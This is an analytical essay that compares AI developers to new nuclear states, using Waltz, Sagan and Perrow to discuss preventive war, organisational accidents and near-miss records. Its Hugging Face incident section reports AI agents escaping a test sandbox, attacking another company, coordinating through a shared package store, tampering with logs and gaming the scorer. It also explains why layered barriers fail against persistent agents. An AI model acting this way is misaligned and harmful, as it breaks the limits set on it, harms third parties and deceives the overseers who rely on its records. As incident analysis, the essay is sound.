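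Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could cause a war even without a deterrence plan. The race would encourage automated warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win, and one might have suffered a serious cyberattack without knowing it. A state might also fight because it expected to fall permanently behind.

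Rendall and colleagues take the doubts about preventive war seriously, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear state attacking another over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. An AI race could also turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effect of superintelligence on international relations is very hard to predict, and they advise Washington to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to join.

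A promise not to abuse superintelligence would do little to calm a rival. Delaney explains that the United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was dominant. A rival could therefore have reason to launch a preventive attack even if the leading state's intentions were not hostile.

### What another project adds

Each new AI project gives nervous governments another target. If only states with AI projects could attack one another's projects, N states would have N(N − 1) possible attacks among them, so two states would have two, three would have six and ten would have 90. But sabotage mainly requires spies, hackers and missiles, and a state can have these without being at the AI frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals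 or stealing their models. If nine states can already attack, a new project in one of them adds eight possible attacks, one by each of the other states, however many projects already exist.

More potential attackers also mean more false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any single rival considers it an unacceptable risk. If each rival independently has an illustrative 10% chance of reaching that conclusion, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 61% with nine. Having more rivals makes it harder for a reckless project to succeed, but it also makes an attack on a careful project more likely.

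Under MAIM, a rival can punish a developer for taking risks, which was missing when Waltz's argument was applied to AI developers. But the rival can do this without an AI project of its own, so this is not an argument for having more developers. A better argument is that a second state close behind the leader has less reason to panic. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that dominance may require a large lead, and that competitors could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models. Two closely matched projects might then be less likely to provoke a preventive attack than one project far ahead, though close competition may also make both less careful.

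A new nuclear state is most exposed to attack until it can retaliate, and after that the danger should diminish. An AI project has no equivalent point of safety, because each large advance may alarm its rivals again. Each additional AI project could therefore bring a risk of preventive war that lasts as long as the project keeps advancing.

### Companies under one government

This reasoning is about states, but most frontier developers are American companies. OpenAI need not fear that Google will bomb its data centres. The same police and courts protect both, and the government can inspect either company or order it to stop without starting a war. Another American company therefore adds no new pair of potential enemies within the United States.

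The number of American companies may still matter to China. If Beijing fears that any one of them could give Washington a decisive lead, it has to be able to stop them all. Suppose there are five companies and sabotage has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all five is then only 33%. Like Iran's scattered nuclear sites, several companies are harder to disable than one, so the threat of sabotage is weaker and any attack would have to be larger. A single government project would be easier to stop, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it would also look more like a bid for domination.

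More companies also mean more people who could provoke a foreign attack without the government choosing to take that risk. A country's leaders normally decide whether to build a nuclear weapon, and they can weigh the danger of a preventive strike. In the United States, as Delaney notes, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. One of them might automate its research for commercial reasons and alarm China before US officials understood what it was doing. The government could reduce this danger by supervising companies closely, but that would give a foreign rival more reason to treat their actions as government policy.

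## Why did Sagan expect accidents, and do AI companies fit his account?

Besides preventive attacks, which governments choose to launch, Sagan worried about nuclear disasters that no leader wants. He attributed these to the way large organisations behave. If he was right, AI companies should fail in the same ways. One of them had an accident in July 2026, and much about it is public.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

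In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators assumed it had closed, misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor, but nobody had foreseen the combination. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are normal in some technologies, meaning that the design makes them inevitable, however rare they are.

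As Sagan summarises the theory, Perrow expects these accidents in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what it is. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons had both features.

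A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts was more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which also look complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. In their high-reliability theory, they attributed this record to leaders who put safety first and pay for it, backups for anything that might fail, training that lets junior staff act correctly without waiting for orders, and constant learning from mistakes.

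Neither theory is easy to refute, because Perrow can always say that a safe organisation hasn't had its accident yet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared the two theories against the record of American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's more pessimistic theory, since the United States had a professional military under firm civilian control and every reason to be careful. Sagan found many more near-accidents than people had known about, and sided with Perrow.

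### What Sagan added

Perrow's theory is mainly about how technical systems fit together. Sagan also considered the people who run them. Organisations have bounded rationality, meaning they can gather and weigh only so much information, so they follow routines and look for trouble where they have met it before. In 1962 the Kremlin badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but the construction crews laid out the sites in the same patterns they used at home, and American analysts recognised the patterns.

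The units of an organisation also have different goals. In the early 1950s, senior American naval officers were reluctant to build missile submarines because they feared losing money for traditional programmes. Civilian outsiders had to push the project through, and the submarines became the hardest part of the American arsenal to destroy.

Failures may also stay hidden. Leaders have an incentive to blame an accident on junior operators, because this clears the leaders and firing an operator is cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting problems. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators looked into it, someone altered the evidence to keep higher commanders from finding out.

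Sagan doubted most of what the high-reliability theorists recommended. He thought that people who expect blame don't help an organisation learn, and that a strong internal culture can lead staff to protect the organisation's reputation and ignore critics. Backups also worried him because they add complexity and sometimes cause the accidents they are meant to prevent.

### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's best example of a dangerous backup comes from the American radar station at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force built the station to give early warning of Soviet missiles, and planned to launch its vulnerable bombers when a warning came. But if the radar link went dead, commanders would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun. The air defence command therefore installed sensors at Thule to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted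 a warning that it controlled, so it also kept a B-52 circling over the base to check whether the station was still there.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 carrying four thermonuclear bombs, apparently because cushions had blocked a heating vent. The crew bailed out, one of them died, and the plane hit the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

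If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had fully detonated, the radar link would have failed, the sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the B-52 would have stopped answering. Commanders would have taken these as three separate confirmations of a Soviet attack. If each channel had an independent 1% chance of giving a false sign of attack, all three would give one together only one time in a million. But one crash could produce all three signs, so the real chance was at least that of such a crash. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or the Strategic Air Command had considered this. Even after civilians cancelled the airborne alert in 1968, the command still planned to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

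Sagan generalised the point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. He described three ways in which extra protection can backfire:

- Common-mode error: the backup fails from the same cause as the thing it backs up, or causes the failure itself. Each additional guard, for instance, might be the insider who helps the thieves.
- Social shirking: people take less care when they believe somebody else is also watching.
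- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take bigger risks, like a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes.

Backups can still help. A second guard makes a site safer if he is honest and alert and his presence doesn't tempt the managers to leave the gate open, so the number of guards alone doesn't measure how safe the site is.

### Why newcomers might do worse

Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should find their weapons harder to manage than the old ones did. Sagan replied that it would be worrying enough if they only matched the American safety record, and he gave reasons to expect them to do worse. One was that some could not afford good safety devices. United Nations inspectors who examined an Iraqi bomb design in 1991 thought a rifle bullet could set the bomb off.

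Secrecy makes this worse. A government that hides its programme allows less outside scrutiny of safety and can't fully test safer designs. New nuclear states also tend to border their enemies, so they have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. If they fear that an attack will kill their leaders, they may let junior commanders decide whether to launch. Saddam Hussein did this with his chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, telling officers to fire at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack.

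Political turmoil encourages haste. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's nuclear weapons programme had a missile fired 800 kilometres across the country with a live nuclear warhead on board. He apparently knew the risk but thought the programme needed a public success.

Sagan also expected civilian control to be weaker in many new nuclear states. He cites Pakistan, where the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto said the army did not consult her before ordering the assembly of the country's first nuclear weapon in 1990. But even strong civilian control may not be enough. In 1986–87, India's army held an exercise called Brasstacks with about 250,000 troops near the Pakistani border. Two senior officers' accounts persuaded Sagan that the army chief hoped to provoke Pakistan and gain an excuse to destroy its nuclear programme. One of the officers wrote that India's prime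 minister did not know. Others consider Brasstacks an ordinary exercise that Pakistan misread.

Sagan thought the newcomers were safer in one respect. Some of them kept only a few weapons, stored the parts separately and away from the missiles or aircraft, and put civilians in charge of the warheads. A weapon in pieces can't go off by accident or be launched on a mistaken order. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like these states. He also feared that American help with safety might lead newcomers to believe they could keep large arsenals on high alert.

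### The optimists' reply

Waltz pointed out that the old nuclear states had controlled their weapons even when the weapons were crude and relations were at their worst, and he trusted new nuclear states to do the same out of self-interest. In his later exchanges with Sagan, he added that the fear of accidents helps prevent them. He cited the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy and Khrushchev ended quickly because mishaps had frightened them. He also thought a handful of weapons would be easier to guard than thousands.

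Sagan answered that Waltz had confused what a rational state should do with what real states do. Even Waltz's general theory of international politics does not require states to be rational. It holds only that states that do badly will imitate the successful ones or "fall by the wayside". Sagan said this is little reassurance if falling by the wayside means using nuclear weapons.

The more damaging objection is to Sagan's evidence. David Karl argued in *International Security* in the mid-1990s that pessimists had generalised from two superpowers with huge arsenals ready to launch, whereas new nuclear states had small arsenals and simpler arrangements. Sagan's own remarks about disassembled weapons support Karl's argument. If most accidents happen because arsenals are large and ready to launch, an organisation with few weapons may be safe despite its biases.

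Sagan's cases also don't control for other possible causes (omitted variables). China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. Sagan partly blames the army's habits, though he also acknowledges technical problems and the Cultural Revolution. Countries with powerful armies are often poor, threatened and unstable too, and any of these could delay a missile programme or make it more accident-prone. Unless those factors are accounted for, nobody can tell how much of the trouble the army caused. This weakens his claim that newcomers will do worse, but not his evidence of serious failures in the United States.

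### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

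The table follows OpenAI's technical report, which the company published on 26 August.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and around this time an internal team notices some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service. Responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of it and take it offline |
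| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the break-in with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of source code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The harm was far less than an AI catastrophe, but the agents had attacked another company for days before OpenAI knew.

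### Does it fit Perrow and Sagan?

Interactive complexity is the easiest feature to find. OpenAI described "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same internal store of software packages, many with the same login, and left one another messages there.

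OpenAI had set up that store partly so that agents could get software without contacting the public internet, but it became their main way of reaching it. This resembles Thule, where a safeguard against false alarms could have caused one.

Tight coupling fits AI companies less well. Commanders under nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond, and standing down can itself be dangerous. A company can stop a test of an AI model, though it loses time and money. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert on 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, but did not use them. The agents' speed left less time to respond once they were inside.

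So the incident is only partly a normal accident. Perrow's theory helps to explain why the agents first got out, since few people would have predicted that combination of causes, but not why OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general goes further, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. No court has ruled on this. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

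Sagan's additions explain the missed warnings better. After the July outage, responders repaired the service and removed the shared login from new work, but the leaders of incident response did not understand that agents were using the service to talk to one another. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than on research tests like this one. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This looks like bounded rationality, since the company focused on the kinds of activity it had already learned to monitor.

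The way OpenAI first classified the incident also obscured its cause. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unwanted strategies on hard tasks, which is a problem with what the models learn to do. A security team responds to an intrusion by finding and closing the hole, but the agents then look for another.

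OpenAI's goals also conflicted. It ran the models with some safeguards off to measure what they could really do. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous capability, but it means the safety test creates some of the danger. Sagan's overcompensation may have played a part, if confidence in the test environment made people more willing to remove the other protections. The public record does not show whether this happened, or whether any team held back because it expected another to act.

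### Did anyone hide anything?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff concealed the incident the way the officers at Malmstrom did. The company told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and it told the public a day later. On 6 July it also told JFrog, the maker of the package store, about the first software flaw.

Outsiders can't yet judge OpenAI's own conduct very well, though. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact what they published, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the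 earlier incidents during training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. So although they could say a good deal about the agents, they could say little about why people had let the tests continue, which matters most for Sagan's theory.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, and they warn that their colleagues are now afraid to talk. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that it still supports outside evaluation. If the researchers are right, the dismissals are close to what Sagan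 feared from an organisation that worries too much about its reputation. Even if this was an ordinary breach of the rules, as OpenAI says, other staff might wrongly conclude that they would be punished for speaking out.

The second dispute is the lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and some of the unpublished ones may have been trivial. Still, a gap that large would show that outsiders' counts of incidents are a poor guide to how often they happen.

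### Agents that look for the gaps

The accidents Perrow describes happen when several faults coincide by chance, and enough independent barriers can make that extremely unlikely. Unlike a warhead, the agents at OpenAI searched for faults, and when a barrier stopped them they tried something else.

Barriers give less protection against an agent that can keep trying. As in the Thule example, three independent barriers that each have a 1% chance of failing will all fail only one time in a million. Now suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier on each try, can make 300 tries at each one, and keeps any progress it makes. It has a 95% chance of passing any one barrier and an 86% chance of passing all three. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a barrier that would contain accidental faults may not contain such an agent. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, that controls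 need to overlap and be independent. The number of tries matters most, but more barriers still help, particularly if a failed attempt sets off an alarm and somebody stops the agent.

Wijk and colleagues report a great many tries at OpenAI, which launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the unofficial message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test.

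The agents also tried to cover up their failures, which Sagan had expected only people to do. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, though the two statements may refer to different records. Both groups agree that the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and both found little or no sign of attempts to deceive people.

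A simple incentive may explain this. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports second-hand on an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. On their reading, an agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one that the scorer caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Unlike Sagan's operators, who kept quiet to avoid punishment, these agents had no incentive to be honest. This is mildly encouraging, because a company can change a scoring rule more easily than an army can change its culture. But the company first has to find the bad rule among a vast number of training tasks.

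Sagan's remedy of keeping weapons in pieces is also harder to apply to AI. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy while its parts sit in separate buildings, but an AI system has to run to be useful, and it often needs tools and data as well. OpenAI came closest to disassembly afterwards, when it made the research model safe but useless by stopping all training and use of it and moving the affected versions to restricted storage. A company can still keep dangerous models away from the internet and from each other, though OpenAI wrongly thought it had done so.

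### Would another company make the same mistakes?

OpenAI is a hard test of Sagan's account among AI companies, much as the United States was among nuclear states. If one of the richest developers could miss these warnings, a newcomer with fewer security staff could too. The newcomer would pose this danger only once its models were capable enough to break out, but a frontier developer's models are by definition among the most capable.

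Sagan did not think new nuclear powers would repeat exactly the same mistakes as the old ones, and new AI companies don't have to repeat older companies' mistakes either. They can install JFrog's fixes, read OpenAI's report, and copy OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A nuclear state rarely has such a detailed account of a rival's accident.

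A company can copy a rule more easily than the willingness to follow it. On 27 June OpenAI's responders already knew that the agents were using the package store in ways nobody intended, and they could have stopped the test. To stop a similar test, someone on call at another company will need to believe that management would rather lose a week's work than take the risk. The high-reliability theorists are right that this depends on leaders, and a newcomer anxious to catch up may have leaders who would take the risk.

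If California's allegation is true, OpenAI later became much faster at noticing trouble but was still slow to stop it. IBTimes UK reports the state's claim that another agent escaped during training on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run went on for another two hours before people stepped in.

Other faults come with the technology. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by an unintended route, occurs in all current frontier language models. A newcomer that trains its models the same way will probably have the same problem, even if it runs its security team well. In the earlier formula, reward hacking belongs largely to the shared hazard and a failure to act on an alert belongs to the individual company, and the Hugging Face incident would not have happened without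 both kinds of fault.

Learning also requires companies to tell each other what went wrong. METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's repairs would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Sagan doubted that nuclear states would share this kind of information, because new nuclear states would fear exposing their weaknesses. AI companies have the same fear, and a lawsuit that cites what OpenAI told investigators gives their lawyers another reason to say little. Legally requiring every company to disclose this information would reduce the problem, because a company would no longer stand out for being honest.

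Sagan's warning about safety help also applies to AI companies. If they had better test environments, they might run more dangerous models in them, which would offset some of the safety gained.

Even a new company that adopted every known fix would add to the total risk unless it also made the others safer, for example by sharing a fix they would have missed. But most of the lessons from July came from an existing company, and its competitors could learn them without a new one entering the field.

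## What do near misses show about adding more actors?

No war between nuclear states has escalated to nuclear use, so researchers have counted near misses instead, which are events that could have led to nuclear war but did not. If each new nuclear state brings its own accidents, a good record of near misses should show it.

### Two collections of incidents

The largest collection is by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. They list 60 incidents between 1945 and January 2018 that might have threatened to become nuclear war, including the one that did, the Second World War. They distinguish 14 ways in which such a war could start, which fall into four groups:

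| How a nuclear war could have started | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A government escalates a war or crisis on purpose | 29 | Kargil, 1999 |
| A war or crisis escalates although nobody wants it to | 5 | Soviet submarine B-59, 1962 |
| A bomb goes off through accident, theft or terrorism, and a state takes it for an attack | 11 | Goldsboro, 1961 |
| A false alarm makes a state believe it is under attack | 15 | NORAD training tape, 1979 |

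The 60 incidents vary widely in seriousness. In 1990 the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, commissioned a study of using nuclear weapons against Iraq's army because, he said, he was curious. In 2014 the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. At the other extreme, a bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one of them failed.

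Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) are more selective in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House. They describe 13 cases in which they believe misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, and they leave out accidents with the weapons. Six cases involve the Soviet Union or Russia, four involve the United States, two involve India and Pakistan, one involves Britain and one involves Israel, with one case counted for both superpowers. Eleven of the 13 are also on Baum and colleagues' list, so the two lists are largely the same evidence. The political scientist Andrew Bennett counts 12 cases of leaders using or possibly considering nuclear weapons and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

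The false alarms and weapon accidents matter most here because Sagan expected more of them. Baum and colleagues list 18, of which 13 are American, four Soviet or Russian, and one French. Israel, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea are the source of the danger in eight of the 60 incidents, none of them a false alarm or weapon accident. Seven are wars and crises, and the eighth involves Pakistani scientists who offered to help al-Qaeda.

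### Five near misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 produced several near misses within days. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow that it would do this, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, who was out of contact and thought war might have begun. He ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow its launch. The communications officer later said that Arkhipov had calmed the captain down, but that the crew was never close to firing the torpedo on purpose. That same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and the fighters that left Alaska to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could physically fire without anyone's permission.

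On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, loaded a training tape into a live computer, which then reported a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. Radar and satellites showed nothing, and officers called off the alert after six minutes. Less than seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another series of false alarms. During one of them Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from telling President Carter when another call cancelled the warning. Lewis and colleagues date this episode to 1980 in one chapter and 1979 in another, which shows that the details are uncertain even for a famous case.

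The outcome of the Soviet alarm of September 1983 depended more on one man. A satellite warning indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to tell his superiors at once because they would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a first strike, and the system could not detect any missile trails. He reported a false alarm, though he wasn't sure it was one. Reflected sunlight had triggered the warning.

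In January 1995 Russian radar detected a research rocket off the coast of Norway that looked like a submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew. Russian forces went on alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. The alarm ended when Russian satellites detected no further launches.

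On 9 March 2022, after both collections had been compiled, India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan before crashing. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

### Safeguards or luck?

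Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, because individuals averted disaster several times by using their own judgement, often against the rules. Baum and colleagues cite the opposite view from the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, who argues that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war and that the alarms are evidence that the safeguards work.

The five cases give each side some support. In 1979 and 1995, people checked a warning against a second source of information, as intended. The moonrise alarm of 1960 is less reassuring. An American radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack, and NORAD dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, happened to be in New York. B-59 is hard to classify. According to Lewis and colleagues, a launch from that submarine required three officers to agree, while the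 three other submarines in the squadron required only two. The rule was a safeguard, but it was partly luck that the crisis happened on the submarine with the stricter rule.

The significance of Petrov's case depends on what would have happened if he had followed his orders. Lewis and colleagues concede that his superiors might have been just as sceptical as he was. A former head of nuclear command and control on the Soviet General Staff said that such alarms were frequent, so senior officers may well have learned to distrust them. If so, following orders would have led to a frightening phone call but not to a nuclear war.

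To choose between the two readings, one would need to know how often people in the same position would have made a different decision. Several kinds of evidence could help:

- Complete logs of false alarms, including the dull ones, with the stage at which each one stopped. If hundreds of alarms all ended at the first check, that would favour the safeguards. If many reached the last person before a launch, it would favour luck.
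- Records of what the next person in the chain knew and intended.
- Realistic tests in which many officers see the same warning without knowing that it is a drill. This would measure how typical Petrov was, though the NORAD tape is a reminder that a realistic drill can itself cause an alarm.

The published cases are too few to show that a false alarm is unlikely to lead to a launch. If every false alarm had the same chance of leading to one, the 15 on Baum and colleagues' list would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above 18% per alarm. A list of 300 harmless alarms would lower that limit to 1%. Discovering more harmless alarms can therefore be evidence that the safeguards work, even though each discovery makes the past sound more dangerous.

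Analysts can still use near misses to improve an estimate of the risk of war by breaking the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman did this in 2008 for a crisis like the Cuban one. From the historical record, he estimated that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that a third of them become crises. He had no data on how often a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that would lead to full-scale war, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk of full-scale war between one in 5,000 and one in 200. The first two steps, for which there is data, matter least to the disagreement between Tertrais and Chatham House.

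### What zero nuclear attacks can tell us

A simpler approach is to count years without nuclear use. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial, p, is below about 3/n. This rule of three comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05.

Between the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945 and the autumn of 2026, the nine present nuclear states and South Africa had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 529 state-years. The United States accounts for 81 of these, the Soviet Union and Russia for 77, and North Korea for 20. None of these states used a nuclear weapon in war during that period, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of use of about 0.57% per state-year, or about 5% a year for nine states. Counting Pakistan from the late 1980s, or including the three states that inherited Soviet weapons, hardly changes the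 result.

The count starts just after the only nuclear attacks, and including them would raise the limit to about 0.9% per state-year, or 8% a year for nine states. There is a good reason to leave them out, since no other country could retaliate in 1945, but then the calculation already assumes that deterrence changed something. Like the years of peace between Britain and France, state-years are also not independent tests. For example, five of Baum and colleagues' 60 incidents took place during the Cuban crisis.

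There is also a selection effect. Baum and colleagues point out that a large enough nuclear war would leave few people or none to study the record. Historians will therefore tend to find themselves in a world that has escaped such a war, whether or not the odds of escaping were good. The effect is weaker for a small nuclear war, which would leave plenty of historians.

For the question of numbers, the main difficulty is that the limit of 5% depends on an assumption about how risk changes with the number of states. Multiplying a risk per state-year by nine assumes that the total rises in proportion to their number. The same absence of nuclear attacks gives other limits under other assumptions:

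| How total risk depends on the number of states, N | Upper limit per year with nine states | With ten |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/N | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Stays the same | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Rises in proportion to N | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Rises with the number of pairs | 6.3% | 7.9% |

A strong optimist might believe the first row, and a pessimist worried about wars between nuclear rivals might believe the last. All four rows are compatible with the record, which fits a tiny risk as well as a moderate one, so we can't tell from it whether a tenth state would raise or lower the total risk.

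### Whose near misses get counted

The number of near misses has varied over time, unlike the number of nuclear attacks, so it can be compared with the number of nuclear states. The comparison seems to favour Waltz. Of the 18 false alarms and weapon accidents on Baum and colleagues' list, nine happened in the 1960s, when there were four to six nuclear states, and two happened after 2000, when there were eight or nine.

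But the United States kept armed bombers in the air for much of the 1960s, and it had far more weapons then than it has now. Its old files have also had decades to be released. Any of these could explain why the list of near misses has fewer recent entries, even if new nuclear states made no one more careful.

The differences between countries are just as misleading. Per year of having nuclear weapons, the United States has over 50 times as many of these 18 incidents as all the nuclear states other than Russia combined. It had more opportunities for accidents, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the American incidents, because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it closely. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about Britain and the United States, and argue that both deserve credit for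 their openness.

Even Britain's record has gaps. British aircrews remember the whole nuclear bomber force going to five minutes' readiness for some hours on the afternoon of 27 October 1962, but half a century later Lewis and colleagues could not establish why. They found no reported case of China nearly using nuclear weapons inadvertently, and say that less is known about North Korea than about any other nuclear state. In a short article with the same title as their report, *Too Close for Comfort*, co-author Aghlani says that secrecy probably hides other close calls.

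This bias affects the newer nuclear states, which are the ones that matter for the argument about numbers. The world learned of India's 2022 accident because the missile came down in another country. If it had landed in the Rajasthan desert, the accident might never have appeared on any list. We can't tell from the collections whether the absence of accidents in the newer nuclear states means that small arsenals with simple arrangements are safer, as Sagan's critics argued, or that these states are better at keeping accidents quiet.

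### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers began to build their own record of near misses in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, four developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability.

| Developer | Outcome | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breaches at three organisations, in six test runs | End of July |
| OpenAI | Breaches of outside systems | 4 August |
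| Meta | Breach of an outside service | Early August |
| Google | Breaches at three companies | 18 September |

These breaches give weaker support than they first appear to for the view that each developer adds its own risk. Four companies trained four different families of models, and all of them gained unauthorized access to systems, but all four companies were clients of the same contractor. That contractor, Irregular, is an Israeli company with about 35 employees that runs security tests for AI developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four were part of one issue. Irregular's test systems had a live internet connection, while the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

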